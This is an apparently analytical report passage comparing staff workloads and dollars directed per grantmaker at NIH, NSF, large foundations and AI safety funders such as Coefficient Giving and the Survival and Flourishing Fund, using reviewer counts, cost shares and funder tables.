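Outside accountants do part of this work too. Any organization that spends at least $1 million a year in federal awards must have its accounts and those awards audited. NIH keeps a list of recipients with bad findings and can attach conditions to their grants. GAO linked about 10 percent of the NIH money recipients spent in 2020 to 2022 to an audit finding, but only about 0.5 percent to a severe or persistent one. All 36 recipients with such findings were already on NIH's list. A foundation that backs a new nonprofit usually has no such audit to rely on, so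 its own staff have to look at the finances.

### Review officers and central staff

Byrnes (2024), in *CSR Update*, counted about 255 scientific review officers at NIH's Center for Scientific Review (CSR), which then organized the review of 77 percent of NIH's applications. These officers recruit reviewers and run panels, and in fiscal 2024 each handled an average of about 260 applications, 75 reviewers and nearly 800 written critiques.

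*One Year Later* (Reed, 2026) reports that the other 23 percent of applications went to review branches at 23 institutes and centers, which employed about half of NIH's review staff. Review staff at CSR therefore handled more than three times as many applications per person. Some of this difference came from scale. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the largest institute branch reviewed 4,373 applications in 2024 and that several reviewed fewer than 300. Some came from the type of application, since the institutes reviewed most of the training grants, contracts and large grants with several linked projects. A panel for one of these large grants has much more to read than a panel for a single laboratory's proposal.

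NIH moved all its review work into the Center for Scientific Review (CSR) between March and June 2025. CSR took on about 250 staff and about 30,000 more applications a year, and it had 465 review officers when it reopened after that autumn's government shutdown. Each officer now handles about 190 to 210 applications a year. The higher figure uses the 30,000 added applications, and the lower uses the roughly 20,000 that a 23 percent share implies for 2024.

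Reed and Jacobson each wrote as acting director of CSR, so they had reason to favor the merger. Neither published the costs per application behind NIH's claim that CSR was cheaper. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science* lists the merger among several changes that NIH made without its usual internal consultation and that, in the group's view, undermine peer review.

Central offices also support every program official. GAO counted 46 people in NIH's grants policy office in 2023, up from 19 in 2014. It also counted 26 people who resolve audit findings and 13 who look into misuse of money. The policy office is part of the Office of Extramural Research, which also runs the electronic grants system, closes out finished grants and staffs a help desk. The Office of Extramural Research had 514 people and a budget of $75 million in 2013 and 2014, according to NIH's *2013-2014 OER Report*.

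Clerical staff are the hardest to count. NIH's *Most Efficient Organization Summary* (2003) lists 909 people, including 158 contractors, who did clerical and support work for grants management, review and program staff. They arranged meetings, processed travel, filed papers and answered telephones. NIH planned to pool them and cut the total to 677 immediately and to 613 by the fifth year. Electronic systems have probably since removed some of this work.

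The table starts with the 1,686 program officials of 2023 and adds each group in turn. The totals are a rough reconstruction because the counts come from different years. The count of review officers is from late 2025, the figures for the rest of the central office are from 2013 and 2014, and the clerical figure is the final target in the 2003 plan.

| Staff counted | Running total | Awards per person | Grant money per person |
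|---|---|---|---|
| Program officials | 1,686 | 38.5 | $21.2 million |
| Plus 497 grants managers | 2,183 | 29.8 | $16.3 million |
| Plus 465 review officers | 2,648 | 24.5 | $13.5 million |
| Plus 85 policy, audit and integrity staff | 2,733 | 23.8 | $13.1 million |
| Plus about 495 others in the central grants office | 3,228 | 20.1 | $11.1 million |
| Plus 613 clerical staff | 3,841 | 16.9 | $9.3 million |

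The first three rows are fairly reliable. The last two could be off by several hundred people, partly because the central office may have absorbed some of the clerical staff. Even so, there is probably more than one support worker for each program official, and counting them cuts the money per person roughly in half.

The same adjustment is larger at NSF. In fiscal 2024, NSF evaluated 40,000 proposals and made 11,000 awards on an appropriation of $9.06 billion. If it still had the 506 program officers of 2016, that was 79 proposals, 22 new awards and $18 million per officer. Dividing instead by the roughly 2,000 people NSF employed in early 2025 gives 20 proposals, 5.5 awards and $4.5 million per employee. NSF officers appear to handle far more money than Gates Foundation officers do, but NSF's $4.5 million per employee is not far above the Gates Foundation's $3.3 million.

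### Administrative cost shares

A funder's administrative share is the part of its budget that pays for running the organization. In fiscal 2021, Congress gave NSF nearly $9.1 billion, of which $8.7 billion was for programs, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process* (2023). The remaining 4 percent, about $400 million, pays for most of NSF's staff and offices, its inspector general and its board. This share probably leaves out much of the cost of review panels and of officers on loan from universities, whom NSF can pay through grants.

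NIH's share has to be estimated from its staff numbers. NSF's $400 million, which includes offices and equipment, comes to about $200,000 for each of its 2,000 employees. At that rate, the 3,841 people in the table would cost NIH about $770 million, or 2 percent of the $35.7 billion it awarded in 2023. This estimate leaves out institute directors and their offices, most IT contractors and the cost of running NIH's own laboratories.

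The Gates Foundation spent $8.47 billion in 2025, of which $1.17 billion, or 14 percent, went to its own operations. The operations figure leaves out the separate trust that manages the endowment. It also leaves out $895 million in charitable contracts, some of which may pay for work that employees would do at another funder. Without the $1.62 billion that goes mostly to intermediaries such as the Global Fund, operations would be 17 percent of spending.

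| Funder | Running costs | Share | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2023 (estimate) | $770 million | 2% of grant money | Institute leadership, IT contractors |
| NSF, 2021 | $400 million | 4% of appropriation | Much of the pay of loaned officers, review panels |
| Gates Foundation, 2025 | $1.17 billion | 14% of spending | Endowment management, contracted work |

The Gates Foundation's 14 percent pays for strategy, advocacy and the search for grantees, which are a smaller part of the work at NIH, so the sevenfold difference is not a measure of waste. Government agencies also shift more of their costs to others. Universities run grants offices that prepare budgets and reports, and NIH and NSF pay for part of that through the overhead in each grant, which counts as research money. Outside reviewers provide most of the expert judgment and cost the agencies very little.

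A foundation's budget share is also a poor guide to how many people it needs per grant. Support staff made up 559 of the Wellcome Trust's 1,051 employees in 2024, and about 91 of Packard's 149 employees worked outside the programs in 2025. Both had more than one other employee for every person who might run grants.

### How many people review

About 19,000 people reviewed applications for CSR in fiscal 2024, according to Byrnes. They wrote more than 200,000 critiques of about 67,000 applications, or about three per application and 10 or 11 per reviewer. CSR held about 1,200 review meetings that year. Across all of NIH, including the institutes' own branches, nearly 25,000 people served as reviewers each year in 2013 and 2014.

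A single round of review now takes almost as many reviewers as CSR once used in a year. In November 2025, CSR rescheduled 567 meetings with 18,900 reviewers, about 33 per meeting, for more than 30,000 applications. The reviewer total probably counts a person once for each meeting, and it covers the whole agency because the merger had already happened.

NSF keeps more careful counts of reviews than of reviewers. In fiscal 2021, outsiders wrote 169,911 reviews of its 43,606 proposals. Panels alone reviewed 69 percent of the proposals, averaging 3.8 reviews per proposal. Another 23 percent went to both a panel and individual reviewers, and averaged 4.8. Most of the rest had only individual reviews, also averaging 3.8. NSF staff reviewed 3 percent without outside help. The average varied by field, from 3.5 in mathematics and physical sciences to 4.6 in biology.

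NSF's yearly financial reports give a higher average. They list 187,829 reviews of 40,000 proposals in 2024, and NSF's *About This Report* lists 180,000 reviews of 38,000 proposals in 2023, or 4.7 per proposal in both years. The 2021 figure counts only reviews by individuals, not the summaries panels write of their discussions. Adding one summary for each proposal that went to a panel would raise the 2021 average from about 4 to about 4.8, so the 2023 and 2024 counts probably include these summaries.

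The number of people who write NSF's reviews has to be inferred. If each wrote five to ten reviews in 2021, there were between 17,000 and 34,000 reviewers. Officers used to gather more opinions on each proposal. *National Science Foundation Merit Review FY 1996* gives an average of 6.4 reviewers for proposals reviewed only by a panel and 10.5 for those reviewed both by a panel and by mail. Those averages may include panelists who discussed a proposal without writing a review, so the decline could be smaller than it appears.

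### Hours and pay

In NSF's 2019 survey of reviewers and applicants, reviewers reported spending an average of seven hours preparing each review. The figure appears in Bowman's *Initial survey invitation (control)*, a letter inviting people to take the next survey. Only 30 percent of those invited in 2019 responded, and they estimated their time from memory. Conscientious reviewers may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the average.

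NSF's older official estimate, from a paperwork notice, was lower, at one to 20 hours to review a proposal and about five on average. NSF assumed three reviews for each of 64,000 proposals, or 960,000 hours a year, but it acted on only 45,181 full proposals in 2009. The five-hour average is therefore more useful than the total.

Neither figure seems to include the panel meeting, which can last a day or two. For a panelist who writes eight reviews, a 16-hour meeting adds two hours per review.

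Reviewers receive little pay for this time. NSF generally doesn't pay people who write individual reviews, while panelists at both agencies typically get a modest daily payment, plus expenses if they travel. PolicyRisk's *Math Sciences Review Panel Gets Predictable Renewal*, a summary of a federal notice, gives the yearly budget of NSF's mathematics review panel as about $871,000. The panel expected to recommend $331 million in grants, so its budget was about 26 cents per $100 recommended.

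The reviewers' time is worth more than that. NSF valued the time of people answering its survey at the average wage of American college teachers, $79,540 a year, or about $38 an hour (NSF's *Supporting Statement Part A*). At that rate, a seven-hour review is worth $266. This is probably low, because senior scientists earn more than the average college teacher and the figure excludes benefits.

### The labor of outside review

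Outside reviewers write an estimated 152,000 reviews a year for NSF, based on 40,000 proposals with 3.8 reviews each. At seven hours per review, they spend 1,064,000 hours, which equals 591 people working 1,800 hours a year.

| Assumption | Reviews | Hours each | Total hours | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's older estimate of hours | 152,000 | 5 | 760,000 | 422 |
| Hours from the 2019 survey | 152,000 | 7 | 1,064,000 | 591 |
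| NSF's own 2024 count of reviews | 187,829 | 7 | 1,315,000 | 730 |
| Survey hours plus panel meetings | 152,000 | 9 | 1,368,000 | 760 |

The third row is probably too high because a panel summary takes less time than a full review. The second and fourth rows are the most plausible, and they differ only in meeting time. Outside reviewers contribute the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 full-time workers for each of the 506 program officers. At the new minimum of two reviews per proposal, the estimate of 591 would fall to 311.

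At $38 an hour, the 1,064,000 hours that professors spend reviewing are worth $40 million. Paying for them would take about 0.4 percent of NSF's budget and add a tenth to its running costs. Doing the same reviews in-house would take each program officer about 2,100 hours a year on top of the present job, so NSF would have to more than double its program staff.

NIH does not seem to publish hours per critique, but NSF's figure of seven hours can stand in. At that rate, CSR's 200,000 critiques would take 1.4 million hours, or 778 FTEs. Its 1,200 meetings would add about 265 more if each had 33 reviewers for 12 hours. CSR reviews 77 percent of applications, so the total for all of NIH would be about 1,350 FTEs, or 0.8 per program official. Counting these reviewers with NIH's staff would cut the load per person again, from about 17 awards to about 12, and from $9.3 million to about $7 million.

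NSF estimates that applicants spend 120 hours preparing each proposal. For 40,000 proposals, that is 4.8 million hours, or about 2,700 FTEs, which is four and a half times the reviewers' total. Nearly three quarters of those hours go to proposals that NSF declines. An agency that processes many proposals per officer can look efficient partly because universities supply this labor.

### Whether scientists still agree to review

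Outside review depends on scientists agreeing to do it. A third of NSF's formal requests in 2016 produced no agreement to review, so an officer who needs three individual reviews must send four or five requests. Some of the people who accept will submit late or not at all.

In a December 2025 memo, which appears in the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*, NSF gave reviewer fatigue as a reason for requiring fewer reviews. It pointed to increasing demands on reviewers, who also review journal articles, and wrote that getting three outside reviews for certain proposals "can be time prohibitive". NSF wrote the memo to justify a lower minimum during a staff shortage, so it is weak evidence that refusals by reviewers have become more common since 2016.

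NIH's recent experience is more encouraging. The 43-day shutdown in 2025 caused NIH to cancel more than 500 review meetings. CSR staff returned on November 13 and had rescheduled the round by November 26. Jacobson credits reviewers who "said 'yes'" and were flexible about dates. But most of them had presumably already agreed to serve that season, and people are more willing to help in an emergency. Serving on an NIH panel also brings standing and contact with colleagues, which an unpaid written review for NSF does not, so both agencies' results may be typical.

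Before the shutdown, CSR had spread the work more widely. Over 12 years, 0.5 percent of its reviewers had served in 73 or more meetings, and reviewers with very high service were disproportionately likely to have tampered with reviews. CSR limited how often it used the same people. It also appointed fewer full professors to its standing panels. Their share of members fell from 73.5 percent in 2019 to 45.5 percent in 2024, while the share of associate professors rose from 20.7 to 43.8 percent. The number of panel members did not fall.

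Some scientists complained that the critiques had become worse. Byrnes answered that CSR had received fewer than 67 complaints about nearly 67,000 applications in a year. The low number does not prove that the reviews were good, because rejected applicants may think that complaining is useless or harmful. Byrnes acknowledged that CSR has no validated measure of whether its panels pick better science. The National Science Board (2026) recommended in February that NSF invite reviewers from a wider range of disciplines, employers and regions.

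### What reviewers replace

Outside reviewers supply technical judgment. Under a simplified framework introduced in 2025, NIH's reviewers score the importance of the research and its rigor and feasibility, and they mark whether the expertise and resources are sufficient. For 10,513 applications from the first round, Jacobson reports standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the overall score moves when one factor's score moves by one standard deviation. The coefficients were 0.56 for rigor and feasibility, 0.46 for importance, and 0.02 for expertise and resources.

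Before the change, the coefficient was 0.65 for reviewers' approach scores and 0.25 for their significance scores. NIH wanted reviewers to think more about whether a project was worth doing and less about the applicant's fame. The near-zero weight on expertise also reflects the applicant pool, since most applicants work at universities that have already vetted them. A funder that backs unknown people to start new organizations needs to judge the people, and a panel like NIH's would help little with that.

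Reviewers' ratings of technical merit narrow the field but do not settle which proposals are funded. In 2021, NSF declined more than 4,300 proposals rated "Very Good" or better, so program officers had to choose among strong proposals by weighing the mix of new and established scientists and the spread of institutions.

Reviewers also do none of the work that comes before a proposal, such as finding applicants, telling a scientist that an idea is too broad, or persuading two groups to combine their plans. After a panel finishes, staff still have to negotiate the scope and budget, and later decide what to do if the project goes wrong. At Packard, which invites nearly all its applications, staff have made most of the choice before any reviewer could see a proposal.

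NSF's small exploratory grants, called EAGERs, show how the job changes without outside reviewers. NSF funded 283 of 375 EAGER proposals in 2021, or 75 percent, compared with 26 percent of all proposals. Applicants have to discuss the idea with a program officer before they apply, so officers discourage many weak ideas, and those ideas are never counted as proposals.

Using reviewers takes staff time as well. By the estimate above, CSR's 255 review officers, with help from support staff, organized the work of about 1,040 FTEs of reviewers, or about four FTEs each. NSF's program officers organize reviews themselves. A smaller funder can hire a few experts by the hour, as some AI safety funders do with part-time evaluators, but someone still has to find them, check them for conflicts of interest and read what they write.

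Doing without reviewers saves that effort but takes more of the officer's time. At seven hours each, NSF's 79 proposals per officer would take nearly a third of a working year. Each proposal would then get one careful opinion instead of about four, and the officer could not be an expert in every subject.

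## What AI safety grantmakers handle today

AI safety funders seldom use review panels like those at NIH and NSF, so their grantmakers usually judge applicants themselves. The table uses figures from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fullest count of these funders' money and staff, which Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals, last updated on November 1. The staff counts date from autumn 2026, so the last column divides each funder's expected 2026 giving by its staff.

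| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (estimated FTEs) | 2026 money per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Unknown | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Unknown | $100 million | 11 | $9 million |
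| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | Unknown | $100 million | 12 | $8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 | $64 million | 10 | $6 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45 million | 2 | $23 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | Unknown | $40 million | 1 | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million | 2 | $10 million |
| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | About 0 | $11 million | 1 | $11 million |
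| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | Unknown | $10 million | 2 | $5 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $8 million | 2 | $4 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $4 million | 1 | $4 million |

The rows add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, or $13 million per FTE. The rows overlap a little because some of these funders give money to others on the list.

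The staff counts are estimates, and they do not all cover the same kinds of staff. Manifund assumed that about half of the 37 people at Longview, which advises wealthy donors, work on AI safety. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for one of Longview's funds, puts the number of AI grantmakers going into 2026 at six. Longview's $200 million target, which it has since removed from its website, comes to $11 million per person using Manifund's estimate and $33 million using the post's count.

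The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, has the highest ratio, $83 million per person, because Manifund could find only three people publicly named on its AI team. The foundation was still hiring for 15 roles and had not published its AI grants by November, so the ratio divides a guessed dollar amount by an incomplete count of staff.

The estimates also change quickly. In July, the first version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's 70 grant staff worked on AI safety. By November, the estimate was 43 of 119. Coefficient's total staff grew only from about 180 to 217 in that time, so Manifund probably reclassified some existing staff.

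### Coefficient Giving's load

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It accounts for more than half of the money in the table. Of its 119 staff who work on grants, 43 are on AI teams. Manifund added a proportional share of operations, communications and partnerships staff, which brings the AI total to about 75.

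| Measure | Per person on the AI teams (43) | With a share of support staff (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Money expected in 2026, $1 billion | $23 million | $13 million |
| Public grants in 2025, $409 million | $9.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Number of public grants in 2025, 232 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

The last two rows divide 2025 grants by 2026 staff, so they understate what each person handled in 2025, because Coefficient was hiring throughout and some of the 43 had not yet joined. Dividing by the 30 people Manifund counted in July would give about eight grants and $14 million per person for 2025.

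The 232 grants are probably an undercount too. They come from the public lists of two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general, and Coefficient does not list every grant. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety team alone directed $157 million through more than 200 grants in 2025. Its teams for AI policy and for building up the field made many others. The dollar total is more reliable, because Coefficient privately told the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, for *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), that it was over $400 million.

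The technical team's own numbers suggest that each investigator handles far more than five or six grants. In late 2025 the team had three grant investigators, according to Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a recruitment post by one of the three. Dividing the team's 2025 total by three gives more than 65 grants and about $52 million per investigator. The real load may have been heavier, because the team had tripled in size over the year, or lighter, if colleagues helped with screening.

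The numbers differ partly because the 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams include managers, strategists and others who investigate few grants. The technical team also ran an open request for proposals that year, which led to many research grants averaging less than $800,000. Five or six grants per person is therefore a lower bound for the AI teams as a whole, and an investigator working through an open call can handle more than ten times as many.

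Coefficient's own estimates of dollars per grantmaker also vary. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), a job advertisement for its AI and biosecurity teams, gives an average of more than $10 million a year, with many people moving over $50 million in their first year. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI policy team, told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year (Muehlhauser 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Job advertisements are likely to emphasize the largest portfolios, but some new hires could move $50 million even if the average is $23 million, particularly when a single grant can be that large.

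### Larger grants and faster decisions

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million in August, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in his annual letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff would be busy helping to create new organizations.

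Much of the increase came from larger grants. Coefficient approved its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. These three grants total almost $300 million, about $7 million for each of the 43 people on the AI teams. The average grant in the public lists also rose, from $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in the first ten months of 2026, even though those lists leave out the Resolution and Redwood grants.

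Grantmakers had encouraged some of these organizations to ask for more money, for instance to buy more computing power or pay higher salaries. Two grantmakers worked on the Redwood grant and two on the Epoch renewal, so a single recommendation could account for around $35 million of one person's yearly total. Such grants still take work, but investigating a grant 50 times larger does not take 50 times as long.

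Coefficient also shortened its investigations and removed steps from its approval process, especially for grants that were clearly good enough to fund. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, to start an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient presents this speed as an achievement, but the grant is too recent to know whether a longer investigation would have changed the decision.

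The $23 million per person is the amount committed, and the amount paid out in 2026 will be lower. If Coefficient paid out its grants evenly over two years, it would pay about $675 million in 2026, or $16 million per person on the AI teams. Because Coefficient is growing fast, most of the work of overseeing and renewing these grants will also come later.

Coefficient also raised the ratio by handing off small grants to others. In September, it transferred its program for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot's staff, rather than Coefficient's, now assess the program's many small applications. Berger wrote in his letter that moving grantmaking staff to a grantee's payroll is not necessarily a big efficiency gain.

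Even after these changes, Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint. According to Muehlhauser, it closed its open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organizations, and some grantees are waiting for someone to investigate whether they could use more money. It also extended a hiring deadline in May because too few people had applied. Some of Muehlhauser's readers disputed that more grantmakers were needed.

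Most of this evidence comes from recruitment posts, written by people with reason to stress the shortage. 80,000 Hours reports that other large funders have the same problem, but its main funder is Coefficient. Coefficient's hiring does not fully match what it says about the shortage. It planned to add about 70 staff across all its causes in 2026, yet by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have been between hiring rounds.

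### Where the time goes

Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team before moving to Astralis in 2026, divided the job into passive grantmaking, active grantmaking and everything else. He guessed that a third of his time went to the last category, which included advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring and talking to other funders. He acknowledged that other grantmakers may divide their time very differently.

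Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal, an investigator doing passive grantmaking may ask for a different budget, a longer or shorter grant, or payments tied to milestones. Mendel describes a request for $10,000 of computing power that became a $1 million grant after several conversations about more ambitious plans. The recipients later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. In a count of grants, that case and a quick approval of the original $10,000 would each count as one.

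Mendel spends most of his time soliciting better proposals, by writing calls for research and pitching ideas to scientists. Muehlhauser wrote that identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping them start takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications. A new organization usually starts small, so this work shows up in the dollar figures years later, if the organization grows. Coefficient's first grant to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, was $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a side project. MATS now trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year.

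In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), three grantmakers describe their work. Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security, splits her time about equally between meetings, research and writing. Trevor Levin, who works on US policy, describes a Tuesday that included an hour-long call with an applicant for a large grant, a couple of hours of messages, calls with another funder and a grantee, and two hours finishing the written case for a grant.

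The third, Chris Bakerlee, works on biosecurity and may be investigating six to 12 grants at any time. One of his investigations took slightly less than two months. If that is typical, he would complete about 36 to 72 investigations a year by Little's law, some of which end in rejection. That is close to the technical AI team's load in 2025 and well above the average for all 43 people on the AI teams.

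An investigator who spends a third of an 1,800-hour year on other work has 1,200 hours left for grants. At 67 grants a year, that is about 18 hours per grant, including time spent on proposals the investigator turned down. An NSF officer in 2016 could give each proposal about 17 hours but had several outside reviews to read, whereas a Coefficient investigator calls experts and checks references. At five grants a year, the same 1,200 hours would allow 240 hours per grant, enough to recruit a founder and help design an organization.

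After a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving recommends a grant, the grants team decides how to structure it, with help from lawyers where necessary, and carries out due diligence. The team processes more than 1,000 grants a year across all of Coefficient's causes. Its work gives Coefficient's AI grantmakers some of the support that program officials at NIH get from grants management staff.

### Part-time evaluators

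The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has no permanent grantmakers and recruits a new group of part-time evaluators, called recommenders, for each funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has provided most of its money, and Moskovitz joined him as a funder in 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund sets grant amounts through its S-Process, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Recommenders estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be for every application they evaluate, then revise their estimates after discussing them with each other. The funder similarly estimates the value of giving each recommender more money to direct. Software combines the two sets of estimates into grant amounts, which the funder can adjust. In 2025, 12 recommenders recommended $34.3 million in grants.

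| SFF main round | Recommenders | Grants | Money recommended | Money per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 | 88 | $34.3 million | $2.9 million |
| 2026 | 12 | 115 | $63.1 million | $5.3 million |

The number of recommenders stayed the same while the money almost doubled. SFF had expected the 2026 round to recommend $14 million to $28 million. The three recommenders for the "Freedom" group of applications directed a total of $31 million instead of the planned $2 million to $4 million. The amount depended mostly on what the funders wanted to give, so it is a poor measure of how hard anyone worked.

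The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been a recommender, described the job in a reply to Muehlhauser as investigating for a month or two. If all 12 recommenders worked full-time for that long, they would equal one or two FTEs, and each FTE would have directed $32 million to $63 million in 2026. This estimate leaves out the ten staff of SFF's operating company, whom Manifund counts as the fund's FTEs. It also leaves out about 40 speculators, who can each approve fast grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Speculators do much of the screening, because their approval is the usual way into the main round.

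Part-time evaluators mostly assess the applications they receive. They have little time to recruit founders, and most return to other jobs when the round ends. The process can also take months. Applications for the 2026 round closed on April 22, and SFF published its recommendations on September 30. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the operating company, admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that SFF had not carried out some of the evaluators' recommendations.

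Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*), uses a similar system with less work per evaluator. Evaluators do not have to look at every application, and several funders can split the cost of a grant. By November it had 15 confirmed evaluators and expected to direct about $45 million in its first round, or about $3 million per evaluator. Manifund's estimate of two FTEs covers the people who run the platform, so the table's $23 million per FTE excludes nearly everyone who judges the applications.

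Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3 percent. On $45 million, the evaluators would share up to $900,000, or $60,000 each on average, though Lightcone charges less for large donors and waived the fee for at least one fund. An evaluator earns the same for recommending one large grant as for recommending 50 small ones worth the same total, so the fee does not reward careful work on small applications.

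Funders do some of the work too. Habryka estimates that a funder with a trusted evaluator needs two or three hours per round, while one who must first decide which evaluators to trust should allow about ten. Choosing the grants directly takes more like 50 hours. A count of grantmakers doesn't include any of this time.

### Small grants and one-person funds

Unlike Coefficient, BlueDot Impact makes many small grants. By November 1 it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. Resolution's single $160 million grant was 17 times that total.

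| BlueDot program | Grants | Total | Average | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid grants | 1,181 | $3.5 million | $3,000 | 5 days |
| Career transition grants | 95 | $5.7 million | $59,000 | 12 days |

Rapid grants pay up to $20,000 for projects, events and travel, and the application takes about 15 minutes. Career transition grants support people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. They make up 7 percent of the grants and 62 percent of the money.

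Manifund puts BlueDot's grantmaking staff at one full-time equivalent. One person working full time from January to October would have about 1,500 hours, or 1.2 hours for each of the 1,249 grants made in 2026, even if they spent no time on rejected applications. Either BlueDot checks most rapid grants very lightly or more than one person works on them. BlueDot lists about 18 staff, two of whom have the title "talent investor". Light checks may be reasonable for a $3,000 grant, because a few bad grants cost less than the staff time needed to catch them.

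The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that JueYan Zhang started in 2023, is another one-person operation but makes much larger grants. It has made more than 150 since September 2023, or nearly 50 a year. Manifund expects the fund to give $40 million in 2026, though Manifund's own grants database estimates $25 million. The fund takes no open applications and sends some grants through Manifund, whose staff handle part of the administration.

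Few of these funders publish how many applications they receive, so nobody can calculate proposals per grantmaker for the field. One exception is grantmaking.ai, a small program run by Manifund, which divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants in its first round, a success rate of 6 percent. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the applications. The program received about 18 applications for each grant, and the grants averaged about $30,000, so small open rounds can take a lot of staff time per dollar.

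### How many people investigate these grants

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 FTEs worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. The estimate leaves out people who mainly lead programs, advise donors or do related work, and including them raised his total to between 70 and 90.

His range is hard to reconcile with Manifund's count of 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams alone, though Coefficient hired after March and some of the 43 would not fit his narrower definition. Manifund's total of about 140 FTEs for all funders also includes operations and communications staff. Both his range and Manifund's total mostly leave out SFF's recommenders and Lightcone's evaluators.

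| Who counts as staff | People | Share of $1.85 billion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell, grant investigators only | 30 to 60 | $31 million to $62 million each |
| Hazell, with program leaders and advisers | 70 to 90 | $21 million to $26 million each |
| Manifund, with support staff | 140 | $13 million each |

The figures in the first two rows are too high for the end of 2026 because they divide a full year's money by the number of staff in March. If the number of investigators had grown to 80 by November, each would be responsible for about $23 million, the same as the average on Coefficient's AI teams.

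## What the benchmarks imply for dollars per AI safety grantmaker

An NIH program official directs about $21 million a year, and each person on Coefficient's AI teams should direct about $23 million in 2026. Because these figures are similar, one could reason from the older funders to the newer ones in four steps.

1. A grantmaker's yearly dollars equal the new awards that person makes in a year multiplied by the average size of a grant.
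2. Established funders show how many awards one person can handle.
3. AI safety grantmaking is similar enough for their figures to carry over.
4. So an AI safety grantmaker can direct about as much as an NIH program official, or roughly $21 million a year.

Step 1 is true by definition, but it doesn't determine grant size, which donors can set at almost any level. Step 2 uses what funders happen to do as a measure of what people can do. Step 3 leaves out the reviewers, support staff and audited universities that NIH officials can rely on.

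### Grant size

The multiplication in step 1 works at NIH if "size" means an award's full multi-year commitment. An official takes on about 11 new awards a year. Each award runs for about three and a half years at $550,000 a year, or $1.9 million in total, so 11 awards come to $21 million. That equals the yearly payout because NIH's number of awards was changing slowly.

Elsewhere, the total value of 11 awards varies widely with average grant size. Until 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individuals and new projects in AI safety, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 100 to 200 grants, according to Manifund. At its average of about $37,000, 11 grants total about $400,000. At $3.3 million, the average of the grants Coefficient has listed so far in 2026, they total about $36 million.

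Even at one funder, the dollars and the number of grants per program officer can change independently. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports total grant money of $35.2 billion in fiscal 2024 and $35.3 billion in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, the number of new and renewed research project grants fell by 20.5 percent, to 8,161, while the average yearly award grew by 8.9 percent, to $675,000. NIH attributes this partly to paying for more grants in advance. If NIH lost a fifth of its program officials over that year, each official took on about six new or renewed research project grants in both years, but the dollars per official rose by a quarter.

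### The funders on one footing

An NIH official has 11 new awards a year, about twice the 5.4 public grants per person that Coefficient's AI teams made in 2025. Using Manifund's smaller July staff count raises the Coefficient figure to about eight. The NIH official's 38.5 active awards are seven times the 5.4 figure, but they accumulated over several years, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

The table compares all funders by new awards per year and full commitments. The last column divides those commitments by a staff count that includes support workers.

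| Funder | New awards per officer | Commitments per officer | Commitments per person, with support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, 2023 | 11 | $21 million | $9 million |
| NSF, 2024, ordinary grants only | 22 | $12 million | $3 million |
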